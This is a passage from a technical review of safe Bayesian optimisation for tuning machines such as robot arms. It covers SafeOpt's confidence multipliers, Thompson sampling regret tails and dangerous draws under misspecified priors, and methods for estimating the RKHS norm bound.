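SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist, so it should hold for each function separately, not just on average. If the arm resembles the worst of the 100 functions, tuning it ten times from scratch with $\beta = 2$ would have a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one violation, compared with 33 per cent at the average rate. The average also depends on how the researchers generated their functions, and nobody knows whether robots produce similar ones.

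Fiedler and colleagues chose the worst function for its violations, and they argue that this is appropriate when a guarantee claims to cover every function. Chance cannot explain its violation rate of 28.62 per cent, because the standard error over 10,000 runs is less than half a percentage point. The average rate across the 100 functions was 3.95 per cent and none exceeded 28.62 per cent, so at least 14 of them must have had violations. Other functions of norm 10, outside this sample, are probably worse still.

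The same researchers also tested a length scale four times too long, using Matérn kernels and the theoretical multiplier, and violations occurred there too. The paper reports violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the worst function. These rates cannot both be right, because an average cannot exceed the worst case. The test therefore supports the claim that an overlong length scale causes violations, but gives little evidence of how many.

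### A fixed multiplier as cautious search

There is still a reasonable case for $\beta = 2$. In these simulations it got started in 98 per cent of runs, avoided violations in 96 per cent and ended with better scores than the theoretically correct version. Someone tuning a sturdy robot that can survive an occasional fall may well prefer it. Stenger and colleagues similarly say in their 2026 survey that fixed multipliers often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

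Fiedler and colleagues accept that the method has worked on real machines, and object mainly to calling it safe in the original sense. An engineer who picks $\beta$ from experience with other machines is doing cautious optimisation, which is a different problem with different standards. One who finds a good $\beta$ by trial and error on the machine itself has to cause violations to discover which values are too low. They therefore consider a direct comparison between fixed multipliers and the theoretical one meaningless. This seems too strict, because the engineer has to choose one or the other and the table gives some idea of the drawbacks of each. However, a fixed multiplier gives the engineer no failure probability to report to the robot's owner.

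The survey also shows that practitioners adjust more than the multiplier. Safe optimisation studies most often use a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and short length scales, and many keep these settings fixed during the run. A short length scale adds a further safety margin because SafeOpt then certifies only inputs close to earlier trials. Fixing the settings avoids the infinite length scales that maximum likelihood can produce from a few similar scores.

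Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to choose such settings for a truly unknown objective, and they mention one hardware study that attributed its violations to wrong settings. They list several newer derivations of $\beta$, the latest from 2025, but say these are often conservative and still require the right kernel and a known or estimated norm bound.

### Choosing trials for what they reveal about safety

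SafeOpt tries the most uncertain expander or maximiser, but the most uncertain input is not always the one that tells the engineer most about what else is safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measure the second quantity directly. For any input $z$, the model gives a probability that $z$ is unsafe. The entropy of this yes-or-no question is zero when the model is certain and highest, at 0.69 nats, when the probability is one half. The value of a trial at $x$ is the expected drop in that entropy:

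$$\alpha(x) = \max_z \Big( H[z\text{ safe?}] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[z\text{ safe?}\mid \text{score } y \text{ at } x]\big]\Big).$$

The trial must be at a certified input, but $z$ may be anywhere. The average of the entropy over all possible scores has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation whose average does have one.

On the arm, the safe set after the first trial runs from 0.2 to 1.8. A trial at gain 1.8 would give about 0.09 nats of information, mostly about gains near 2.3, whereas repeating gain 1 would give only about 0.003 nats about gain 2.3. The two ends of the safe set are equally far from gain 1, so choosing by uncertainty alone would leave them tied. The information measure is higher at 1.8 because almost no untested gains remain below 0.2.

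*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, used this measure only to explore. The newer algorithm adds a second measure, the information a trial would give about the best safe score, and runs the certified trial with the highest value on either measure. Bottero and colleagues proved that the algorithm learns the best reachable score to any desired precision. It also works on a continuous range of inputs, whereas SafeOpt needs a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three inputs.

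According to the journal abstract, the method needs no "additional explicit hyperparameters", which refers to the Lipschitz constant. The safe set still consists of the inputs whose lower confidence bound meets the threshold, and the safety proof still uses Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier with its norm bound $B$. If the kernel is too smooth, the algorithm would certify dangerous inputs as safe, just as SafeOpt does. It would also underestimate how much it still has to learn about them, because it computes the entropies from the same model.

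## Thompson sampling: rare bad runs and dangerous draws

Thompson sampling chooses each trial partly by chance, which can cause trouble in two unrelated ways. A whole run can go badly because the draws keep peaking at a mediocre input while a better one goes untried. Or, in a run that is otherwise going well, a single draw can peak at a dangerous input, and testing that input can break the machine. Regret theory mostly concerns bad runs rather than dangerous draws.

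### A bad run with a correct prior

Most guarantees for GP-TS limit only its average regret. In March 2026, Takeno and Iwazaki examined how much worse an unlucky run can be when the function really is a draw from the assumed prior. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns just two inputs, A and B. Both scores have prior mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 1/2, and the noise is standard normal. There are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, whenever $T > e$,

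$$\Pr\left(R_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}T\right) \ge c_1\,T^{-c_2}.$$

The proof describes one way in which such a run can happen. It combines three events:

1. Both true scores are extremely high. A's is at least $4\sqrt{\ln T}$, and B's is at least 1 higher still.
2. The running average of the noise at A never drops below −1 in the first half of the run.
3. GP-TS picks A in every trial of the first half.

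Each of those trials has a regret of at least 1, which adds up to at least $T/2$.

GP-TS can stay with A for so long because of the correlation of 1/2. A high average score $\bar y$ at A raises the prediction for B only half as much. After $t$ trials, all at A, the probability that the next draw favours A again is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\bar y}{2\sqrt{(t+1)(3t/4+1)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For large $t$ this is close to $\Phi(\bar y/\sqrt 3)$. If A's true score is 5, the chance of trying B settles at about 0.2 per cent per trial, an average wait of about 500 trials. Further trials at A do not shorten the wait, because they provide almost no new information about B. At the much higher score in the proof, the chance of trying B is at most $1/T$ per trial from the eleventh trial on. Given the first two events, the third therefore has a probability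 of at least 1 in 2,048, however long the run is.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for GP-TS like the one GP-UCB has. In the GP-UCB bound that Kristiadi derives, $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. A similar bound for GP-TS would grow as $\sqrt T$ times powers of $\ln T$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$. If $\delta$ is slightly smaller than $c_1/T^{c_2}$, then $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about $c_2\ln T$, so the bound would be below $T/2$ in a long enough run. Regret would then reach $T/2$ with probability at most $\delta$, but the theorem gives a higher probability than that.

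The event is negligible in practice. The proof uses $c_2 = 17$, so $T^{17}$ is $10^{34}$ for 100 trials. A's true score would have to be at least 8.6, whereas 95 per cent of scores under this prior lie between −2 and 2. Takeno and Iwazaki call the limitation purely theoretical and note that GP-TS often performs very well. The bad run would also be harmless to a machine, because every trial in its first half has an excellent score. The regret comes entirely from too little exploration.

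### How regret depends on δ

Earlier high-probability bounds for GP-TS came from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. Applied to the average regret, this gives a bound proportional to $1/\delta$. Takeno and Iwazaki instead limited the average of the squared regret, $\mathbb{E}[R_T^2] = O(T\gamma_T\ln T)$. Applying Markov's inequality to the square shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

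$$R_T = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{T\,\gamma_T\ln T}{\delta}}\right).$$

The factor due to $\delta$ falls from 100 to 10 when $\delta = 0.01$, and from 10,000 to 100 when $\delta = 0.0001$. If the bound depended on $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ instead, these factors would be only 2.1 and 3.0. Nobody knows whether $1/\sqrt\delta$ is the best possible dependence on $\delta$, or whether anything like Theorem 3.1 holds on a continuous range of inputs.

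The theorem contradicts a 2025 reinforcement learning result by Bayrooti and co-workers, who reported a Thompson sampling bound that depends only logarithmically on $\delta$. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that the error lies in a step borrowed from Chowdhury and Gopalan's frequentist proof. That proof assumes a fixed function, but in the Bayesian setting both the function and the set of inputs that the step refers to are random, so a claimed inequality between one value and a conditional average may fail. They expect that a wider posterior would repair the argument.

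They also suspect that any rule without a setting that promotes exploration has the same weakness. Earlier work proved a similar lower bound for GP-UCB with a fixed multiplier, so an engineer who runs GP-UCB with $\beta = 2$ throughout, as many do, cannot rely on the logarithmic dependence either.

Takeno and Iwazaki proved that, with a squared exponential kernel, the expected number of GP-TS trials that miss the best score by at least a fixed $\Delta$ grows only as a power of $\ln T$. This expectation is an average over functions drawn from the prior, so it does not limit the number of bad trials on a particular machine.

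### Regret tails in simpler bandits

Theorem 3.1 gives only a lower bound on the probability of a bad run, and the true probability may be far higher. With two inputs, the bound on squared regret allows regret of $T/2$ with a probability of order $(\ln T)^2/T$. Results for multi-armed bandits, a simpler problem in which a few separate options have fixed average rewards and no kernel links them, suggest that the true probability may be close to this.

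Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms, including Thompson sampling, whose expected regret is as low as theory allows, growing as $\ln T$. For normal rewards and many other types, they proved that the probability of a regret above $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, up to a regret proportional to $T$. Ignoring constants, about one run in 10,000 has regret that large when $T = 10{,}000$. This usually happens because the best option gives poor results in its first few trials and the algorithm then rarely returns to it. Unlucky noise is enough to cause this, whereas the event in Theorem 3.1 needs a function with extraordinarily high scores.

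A slightly wrong noise model makes regret worse. Fan and Glynn analysed an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for normal rewards. When the best option had a larger variance than the algorithm assumed, expected regret grew as a power of $T$, with an exponent that approached 1 as the true variance increased. Rewards that were correlated over time had a similar effect. More exploration makes large regret rarer, and multiplying it by $1+b$ makes the tail of the regret distribution fall at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration would reduce the frequency of the bad run from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, again ignoring constants.

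*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows that accepting a higher average regret can make very bad runs much rarer. If expected regret may grow as $\sqrt T$ instead of $\ln T$, the probability of a regret proportional to $T$ can shrink roughly as $e^{-\sqrt T}$. Over 10,000 trials, the average regret would be of order 100 instead of 9, but a disastrous run would be practically impossible.

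The $1/x$ tail also depends on the type of reward. Panda and Agrawal (2026) showed in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* that the condition for this tail fails for the class of all rewards within fixed limits, so the tail can be thinner for that class.

One modification of Thompson sampling does achieve a dependence on $\ln(1/\delta)$. "Feel-good" Thompson sampling multiplies the posterior weight of each function by $e^{\lambda \max f}$, which favours functions with high peaks. For linear models with $d$ features, Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret is of order

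$$d\sqrt T\ln(2T) + \sqrt T\ln(1/\delta).$$

The proof requires the true function to belong to the model, with enough prior probability close to it.

None of these fixes is meant to protect a machine, and more exploration can put it at greater risk. In the earlier robot arm example with only gains 1 and 4, ordinary Thompson sampling chose the dangerous gain 4 in 23 per cent of draws. Adding the feel-good term with $\lambda = 1$ raises this to 32 per cent, because the term favours functions with high peaks, which are often high at the untried gain.

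### One dangerous draw

In the same two-gain example, gain 4 has a 16 per cent chance of causing a crash under the model. Thompson sampling picks gain 4 with probability 0.23, so if the model is right, its next trial has a crash probability of 0.23 × 0.16, or about 3.7 per cent. GP-UCB always picks gain 4 here and so has a 16 per cent chance of a crash, which shows that the danger comes from ignoring the threshold rather than from the randomness.

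Small risks add up over trials, as they do over repeated runs. If each trial has an independent 1 per cent chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is 22 per cent over 25 trials and 63 per cent over 100. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over 100 trials requires a risk of no more than about 0.01 per cent per trial.

In a real run, the risk changes from trial to trial. A crash at gain 4 lowers the predicted scores nearby, so later draws peak there less often. The system has to crash before Thompson sampling learns to avoid dangerous gains in this way.

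### Why more draws do not correct a wrong prior

Drawing many functions and checking how many fall below the threshold can make Thompson sampling safer only if the model is right. In the earlier example with a length scale four times too long, the chance of a crash was 0.004 per cent under the model but really 22 per cent. A million draws from this posterior would include about 40 crashes, so the check would closely reproduce the model's figure and give no sign that the true one was higher.

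Using more draws to make each decision can amplify the effect of a wrong prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies a version of Thompson sampling that draws $k$ times from the posterior in every trial, and compares its behaviour under a correct and an incorrect prior over $H$ trials. For some pairs of priors, the difference in behaviour is at least $kH/2$ times the difference between the priors, with both measured in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). If a prior wrongly gives a tiny probability to some attractive outcome, each extra draw is another chance for that outcome to appear and determine the decision.

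New data also does not always correct the model. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe options that succeed half the time and risky ones that may succeed three quarters of the time. The wrong model gives each risky option a probability of only $1/T^2$ of being that good. Over $T$ trials, the chance that Thompson sampling ever tries a risky option is of order $1/T$. When a good risky option exists, Thompson sampling therefore almost always misses it, getting 0.25 fewer successes per trial on average and never collecting the data that would reveal the mistake.

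*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the possible long-run outcomes of Thompson sampling when there are two options and the model is wrong. In some cases it settles on the better option. In a "self-confirming" case, chance determines which option it settles on, and in a "self-defeating" case its beliefs fluctuate forever.

If the prior is too optimistic about a dangerous gain, Thompson sampling will tend to try it, and the machine has to crash before the estimate is corrected. Excessive pessimism about a good gain leads instead to lost performance, because the engineer may never find out that the gain works well.

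Drawing an entire function over a continuous range requires an approximation, and Takeno and Iwazaki leave the resulting error out of their analysis. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) shows that even a very small error can matter. In its example, the approximate posterior omits every function that ranks the better of two options first. Those functions can have so little probability that the approximation is almost perfect by a standard measure of divergence, yet the algorithm never tries the better option.

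### Drawing freely, choosing from a safe set

The most direct remedy is to maximise the random function only over inputs that a separate test has certified as safe. SafeOpt's safety proof holds for any rule that selects from the certified set, including Thompson sampling. On the robot arm, the certified set runs from 0.2 to 1.8 after the first trial, so a draw that peaks at gain 4 cannot lead to a trial at that gain.

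Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, worked this out for linear problems. The reward is $x^\top\theta$ and the safety condition is $x^\top\mu \le C$, where the vectors $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown and every trial gives a noisy measurement of both quantities. One round of their algorithm, Safe-LTS, goes as follows:

1. Estimate $\theta$ and $\mu$ from the data, and build a confidence region for $\mu$.
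2. Keep only the actions that satisfy the safety condition for every $\mu$ in the region.
3. Draw a random $\theta$ around its estimate.
4. Try the action with the highest reward under this draw, among those kept.

All the randomness is in the reward, and the safety test is as strict as in SafeOpt.

The restriction makes it harder to keep exploring. Regret proofs for Thompson sampling need the draw to be optimistic often enough, meaning that the chosen action looks at least as good as the true best one. Early on, the best action may lie outside the certified set, so a draw has to exaggerate the rewards of the certified actions to reach that level. Moradipari and colleagues therefore widen the random perturbation by a factor of

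$$1 + \frac{2LS}{C},$$

where $L$ limits the size of the actions and $S$ the size of the unknown vectors. If all three constants are 1, the draws are three times as wide. With this change, regret grows at the same rate in $T$ and in the number of dimensions as for linear Thompson sampling without constraints. The wider draws do not endanger the machine, because they affect only the choice among certified actions.

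Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, randomise the constraints as well, which makes each round faster to compute. The best action under randomly perturbed constraints may violate the real ones. Their algorithm S-COLTS therefore moves it back towards an action already known to be safe. With high probability it has no violations at all, and its regret is of order

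$$\left(1+\frac{\text{reward gap of the safe action}}{\text{safety margin of the safe action}}\right)\sqrt{d^3T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the known action's reward is 1 below the best and its margin is 0.5, the factor is 3. With a margin of 0.1 it is 11. Moving back in this way relies on the constraints being linear. In a Gaussian process model, there may be a dangerous dip between the drawn input and the known safe one.

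Two other versions need no known safe action, but their total violation may grow as $\sqrt T$. Gangrade and Saligrama call this soft enforcement. It could suit a limit on cost or energy use, but is unlikely to suit a limit beyond which the arm hits the bench.

### Requiring safety under many sampled models

A set of random draws can also replace the confidence band in the safety test. The engineer accepts an input only if its score is above the threshold in all $M$ drawn functions. After the first trial on the arm, gain 4 passes with 84 per cent probability if $M = 1$, with 18 per cent if $M = 10$ and almost never if $M = 100$. Gain 1.5, which is safe, passes with 76 per cent probability even if $M = 100$.

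For a single input, a test with 100 draws is about as strict as a confidence multiplier of 2.5, meaning that an input exactly at that limit has an even chance of passing. A thousand draws correspond to a multiplier of about 3.2, and a million to about 4.8. Strict safety therefore takes very many draws, whereas the confidence bound gives a single input the same protection with a simple formula.

Sampling is more useful when the safety of a decision depends on the function's values at many inputs and no such formula exists. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use sampling for a machine whose movements are uncertain. They draw $M$ possible models of these movements from a Gaussian process prior and, as data arrive, clip each model to the current confidence band. Before each episode, they look for a control policy whose expected cost stays below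 a limit under all $M$ models, with an added margin.

Their safety guarantee needs at least one of the drawn models to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. If the movement model has $d_x$ outputs, this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\right)},$$

where $B$ is the usual bound on the RKHS norm and $\phi(\zeta)$ increases as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B = 3$, $\delta = 0.01$ and one output, at least 412 models are necessary even if $\phi$ is zero. With four outputs the number is about 300 million. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. A smaller number leaves the engineer without the formal guarantee, much like a fixed multiplier in SafeOpt.

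In simulations of a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method satisfied the cost limit in every episode over five repetitions. A version that enforced the limit only for the average model violated it in both tasks. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, which used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, enforcing the limit only for the average model led to higher collision costs. These comparisons support accounting for uncertainty, but the guarantee depends on a correct kernel and a known $B$. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost of an episode, so an individual episode may exceed the limit.

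### Widening the posterior

Chowdhury and Gopalan's version of GP-TS widens the posterior, a change known as variance inflation, which makes optimistic draws frequent enough for their frequentist regret proof. It would also shorten the bad run described earlier. With a true score of 5 at A, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of trying B on each trial from 0.2 to 7.5 per cent, which cuts the average wait from about 500 trials to 13. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that inflated GP-TS also has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T\ln(T/\delta)}$ in the Bayesian setting, but nobody has proved it.

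Without a safe set, inflation makes dangerous draws more common. On the robot arm, inflation by a factor of 5 would raise the chance of choosing gain 4 from 23 to 44 per cent.

Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, gave variance inflation a Bayesian interpretation. A fractional posterior raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For normal noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by $\alpha$. Roy and colleagues also divide the prior variance by $\alpha$. Together, these changes leave the posterior mean unchanged and multiply the posterior variance by $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1/4$ doubles the posterior standard deviation.

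They proved that expected regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for the squared exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels their bound is weaker than the best possible. With one input and smoothness 5/2, it grows as $T^{0.67}$, whereas the optimal rate is $T^{0.58}$. The proof bounds only expected regret, and it needs a prior that gives enough probability to functions close to the true one and a value of $\alpha$ small enough for the length of the run.

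A fractional posterior offsets some of the overconfidence caused by a wrong length scale, but it does not correct the wrong mean. In the length-scale example, setting $\alpha = 1/4$ raises the modelled chance of a crash from 0.004 to 2.4 per cent, still far below the true 22 per cent.

### Estimating rare violations

For one input, the modelled chance of a violation follows directly from the mean and standard deviation. There is generally no such formula for the chance that a random function peaks in a dangerous region, or that the score falls below the threshold somewhere along a path of settings. The standard method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to draw many functions and count the violations. If the true probability under the model is $p$, the relative standard error after $M$ draws is

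$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pM}}.$$

Estimating a probability of 0.1 per cent with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100,000 draws, and a probability ten times smaller takes about a million. The engineer has to repeat the estimate for every candidate path before every trial, while the machine stands idle.

Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, found a cheaper way to check a path. Let $Z_t$ be the uncertain safety value at point $t$ on the path, with a positive mean $\mu_t$ and a threshold of 0. They rescale it to

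$$X_t = \frac{\mu_t - Z_t}{\mu_t},$$

which has mean zero everywhere and reaches 1 exactly where the path becomes unsafe. If $m$ is the median of the highest value of $X_t$ along the path and $s$ is the largest standard deviation of $X_t$ at any point, the Borell–TIS inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1-m}{s}\right)$$

as long as $m$ is at most 1.

The median $m$ is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare event, because half of all draws fall on each side of it. Suppose $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$. The violation probability is then at most 0.023 per cent. Estimating a probability that small by counting violations, to a relative error of 10 per cent, would take about 430,000 draws. If the simulated maxima have a standard deviation of about 0.15, 100 draws give an estimate of $m$ with a standard error of about 0.02. If the true $m$ were 0.02 higher,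 the bound would rise only to 0.034 per cent.

The bound may exceed the true probability, so relying on it alone can mean rejecting a safe path. Tebbe and colleagues therefore also count violations in the same draws. Their preferred method accepts a path if either the bound or the count shows it is safe enough, and rejects it only on the basis of the count. In one simulation, methods that used the bound completed up to 6.5 times as many iterations in the same time as standard Monte Carlo. These methods also learned more accurate models of a fuel-injection system for combustion engines when the permitted risk was 0.1 per cent per path. That limit applies to each path separately, so 100 paths at the limit would have a combined risk of almost 10 per cent if the risks were independent.

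All these probabilities come from the fitted model. Tebbe and colleagues use a squared exponential kernel and fit its settings by maximum likelihood. A few similar scores from safe trials can therefore produce a length scale that is far too long, and a dangerous path could then pass the test.

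## Estimating the smoothness bound, or replacing it with a limit on slope

SafeOpt needs an upper bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the true score, and engineers have no reliable way to derive one. Researchers have tried either estimating $B$ from the trials or replacing it in the safety test with a limit on how steeply the score can change.

### The part of the norm that scores cannot show

Suppose for the moment that the scores contain no noise. After $t$ trials, let $s_t$ be the posterior mean, which then passes through every score. The difference $f - s_t$ is zero at every tried gain, and the norm splits as in Pythagoras' theorem:

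$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s_t\|_k^2 + \|f - s_t\|_k^2.$$

The engineer can calculate the first term, but the second depends on the function's values between and beyond the trials. On the robot arm, a single noise-free score of 1 gives a posterior mean with a norm of 1. The arm's true score function has a norm of at least 2.3, so the hidden part has a norm of at least 2.1. The norm of the posterior mean therefore underestimates $B$, and it approaches the true norm only as trials fill the whole range.

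Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, filled in the hidden part with random functions. The name stands for "probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization". Before each trial, the algorithm estimates $B$ as follows:

1. Draw many random functions, each a weighted sum of copies of the kernel. The copies centred on the tried gains make the function pass through the scores, allowing for noise. The other copies have random centres and random weights between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$.
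2. Compute the norm of each function and take the average.
3. Add a margin for the error in this average.
4. Accept a proposed value of $B$ if it is at least this large, and otherwise draw more functions or raise it.

A small neural network produces a candidate value for the smoothness bound. Its inputs are the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the trials cover the range, and it was trained on artificial functions with known norms.

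The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For $q$ functions with norms between $a$ and $b$, it is

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}}.$$

With 1,000 functions, norms between 1 and 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.35.

Each new trial tightens the estimate by limiting how large the hidden part can be. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable $B$ was 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

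The margin covers only the error from drawing a limited number of functions. The theorem also assumes that the random functions' expected norm is at least the true norm, and drawing more functions cannot make this true. Tokmak and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if the true norm is very large, the trials are few and $\bar\alpha$ is too small.

They compared PACSBO with SafeOpt in simulation on functions with a norm of 2. SafeOpt explored more slowly than PACSBO when it assumed $B = 10$, and it tried unsafe inputs when it assumed $B = 0.4$. PACSBO stayed safe in the second test even though $\bar\alpha$ was set far too low, at 0.04, but this was because of the neural network. With such a small $\bar\alpha$, the random functions were too smooth for the theorem to give a meaningful guarantee. The proof also covers only the estimate of $B$, and the researchers left a safety proof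 for the complete algorithm to later work.

### Ranking the random functions

A year later, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replaced the average with a ranking. Their algorithm draws $m$ random functions, sorts them by norm, discards the $r$ largest and uses the largest remaining norm as $B$. A neural network can raise this value but not lower it. The number discarded is the largest $r$ that satisfies

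$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{m}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{m-i} \le \kappa.$$

This is an application of the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that chooses a decision that holds for a finite random sample and then bounds the probability that it fails on a new case. The bound $B$ can fail for two reasons, each with its own probability. The drawn sample may be unrepresentative, which happens with probability at most $\kappa$. If it is representative, the true norm may still exceed $B$, with probability at most $\gamma$.

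With 1,000 functions, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the algorithm discards nearly 8 per cent of the functions. The theorem assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, the true norm would exceed $B$ about 8 per cent of the time.

Tokmak and colleagues then use the estimated $B$ in a version of SafeOpt. They prove that, with confidence $1-\kappa$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.1 and $\delta$ was 0.01, so the guarantee allows a safety violation in almost 11 per cent of runs.

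The step from one trial to the whole run looks doubtful. The proof keeps the smallest estimate so far, so a single underestimate lasts for the rest of the run. The smallest of 25 estimates is more likely to be too low than any one of them, but the proof gives it the same failure probability. (The pseudocode in the paper keeps the larger value instead. That would support a guarantee for the whole run, since the first estimate would decide the matter, but the bound could then never tighten.)

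To test the estimate, the researchers generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and added trials at random inputs. The algorithm underestimated the norm in 2 cases, whereas $\gamma = 0.1$ would have allowed about 20. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The test functions were random sums of kernel copies, much like the functions that the algorithm draws. They were also fairly smooth, since their norms were at most 10, while a random function with 500 copies and weights between −1 and 1 has an average squared norm of 167 before any data, and so a typical norm of around 13. The inputs also came from the whole range, while a safe algorithm can try inputs only in the safe part.

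The comparison with SafeOpt did use safe exploration. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt with $B = 25$ was too cautious to find the best input in the time allowed, and with $B = 1$ it caused violations. The new algorithm found the best input without violations. The researchers also trained controllers for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and an eight-motor walking robot, and then changed the physics, for instance by adding wind. The algorithms had to adjust each controller without crashing. SafeOpt again caused frequent violations with a low $B$, and with a high $B$ it mostly explored little or stopped early. The new algorithm stayed safe and improved all six controllers.

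SafeOpt's $B$ was a guess in all of these tests, and in the first it was five times too high or too low. The tests show that a bad guess does harm, but not how the estimate compares with a good guess. Part of the improvement is also unrelated to estimating $B$. The new algorithm works in small cubes around the tried inputs, each with its own grid, whereas SafeOpt had to cover the six-input problem with 8 grid points per input and the eight-input problem with 5. SafeOpt hardly explored on those two problems, even with a low $B$.

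### Drawing the noise, or the whole function

The same idea can replace other assumptions. In December 2025, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, applied it to noise that has heavy tails or varies between inputs, which the usual confidence bands do not allow for. Before each trial, the algorithm draws noise values from a distribution that the engineer supplies and takes the largest absolute value as a limit $\bar\epsilon_t$ on the real noise. The confidence multiplier becomes

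$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise variance in the model and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a number below 1 that depends on the tried inputs. The engineer still has to know the RKHS norm, so this method solves a different problem from PACSBO's.

The algorithm needs to draw only a few noise values. With one function to learn, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, it draws 71 for the first trial and 132 for the twenty-fifth. Here $\nu$ is the permitted probability that the real noise exceeds its limit, and $\kappa$ is the permitted probability of an unrepresentative sample.

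The theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$, but the proof seems to support a weaker guarantee. It corrects $\kappa$ for the number of trials but applies $\nu$ to each trial separately. If each trial's noise had an independent 10 per cent chance of exceeding its limit, the noise would stay within its limit in all 25 trials in only about 7 per cent of runs.

The band will often be valid anyway, because it depends on the combined size of the limits, and one large error matters little if the others are small. But the band is also wider. For normal noise on the robot arm, the noise term would be about 14 after 25 trials at one gain, compared with less than 4 in Fiedler and colleagues' formula.

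In one simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the standard band led to a violation and the new one did not. But the standard band was likely to fail because its noise limit was set to 0.00001, while the noise at an input of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1. In a more realistic test, the algorithm tuned a simulated robot arm over 200 trials without a violation.

In April 2026 the group went further and drew the entire unknown function. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, need neither an RKHS norm nor a slope limit. The engineer chooses a set of basis functions and a distribution for their weights. The algorithm then works as follows:

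1. Draw random weights, and random noise for each past trial.
2. Change the weights as little as possible so that the function equals each score minus its drawn noise.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. At each input, use the lowest and highest values among all the functions as the confidence band.

SafeOpt's usual test then certifies the inputs where the band's lowest value meets the threshold. The band can allow for discontinuities because the basis functions may contain jumps.

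The classical version of the scenario approach needs 21,338 functions for a grid of 1,000 inputs when $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$. Most of them have no effect on the result, because only a few functions reach the edge of the band anywhere. A newer version counts those few after drawing and adjusts the number required. In one example, 28 functions determined the band and 674 were enough, although finding that number took 1,877 draws in total.

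The safety guarantee covers one trial at a time. With confidence $1-\kappa$, the next trial is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$. If each trial had an independent 10 per cent chance of a violation, 88 per cent of 20-trial runs would contain at least one. By the union bound, the engineer would have to set $\nu$ to 0.0005 to keep the risk for 20 trials below 1 per cent, which takes very roughly 200 times as many functions.

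Tokmak and colleagues also point out that their adjusted functions generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior. The theorem assumes that, given the data, the true function has the same distribution as the drawn functions. They leave for future work how the method behaves when this assumption is wrong.

### Whether safe trials can reveal a cliff

An obvious objection is that this is circular, because the engineer needs $B$ to know which trials are safe, but the algorithm estimates $B$ from safe trials. If the function changes gradually where the trials are and drops sharply just beyond them, the scores will not show the drop.

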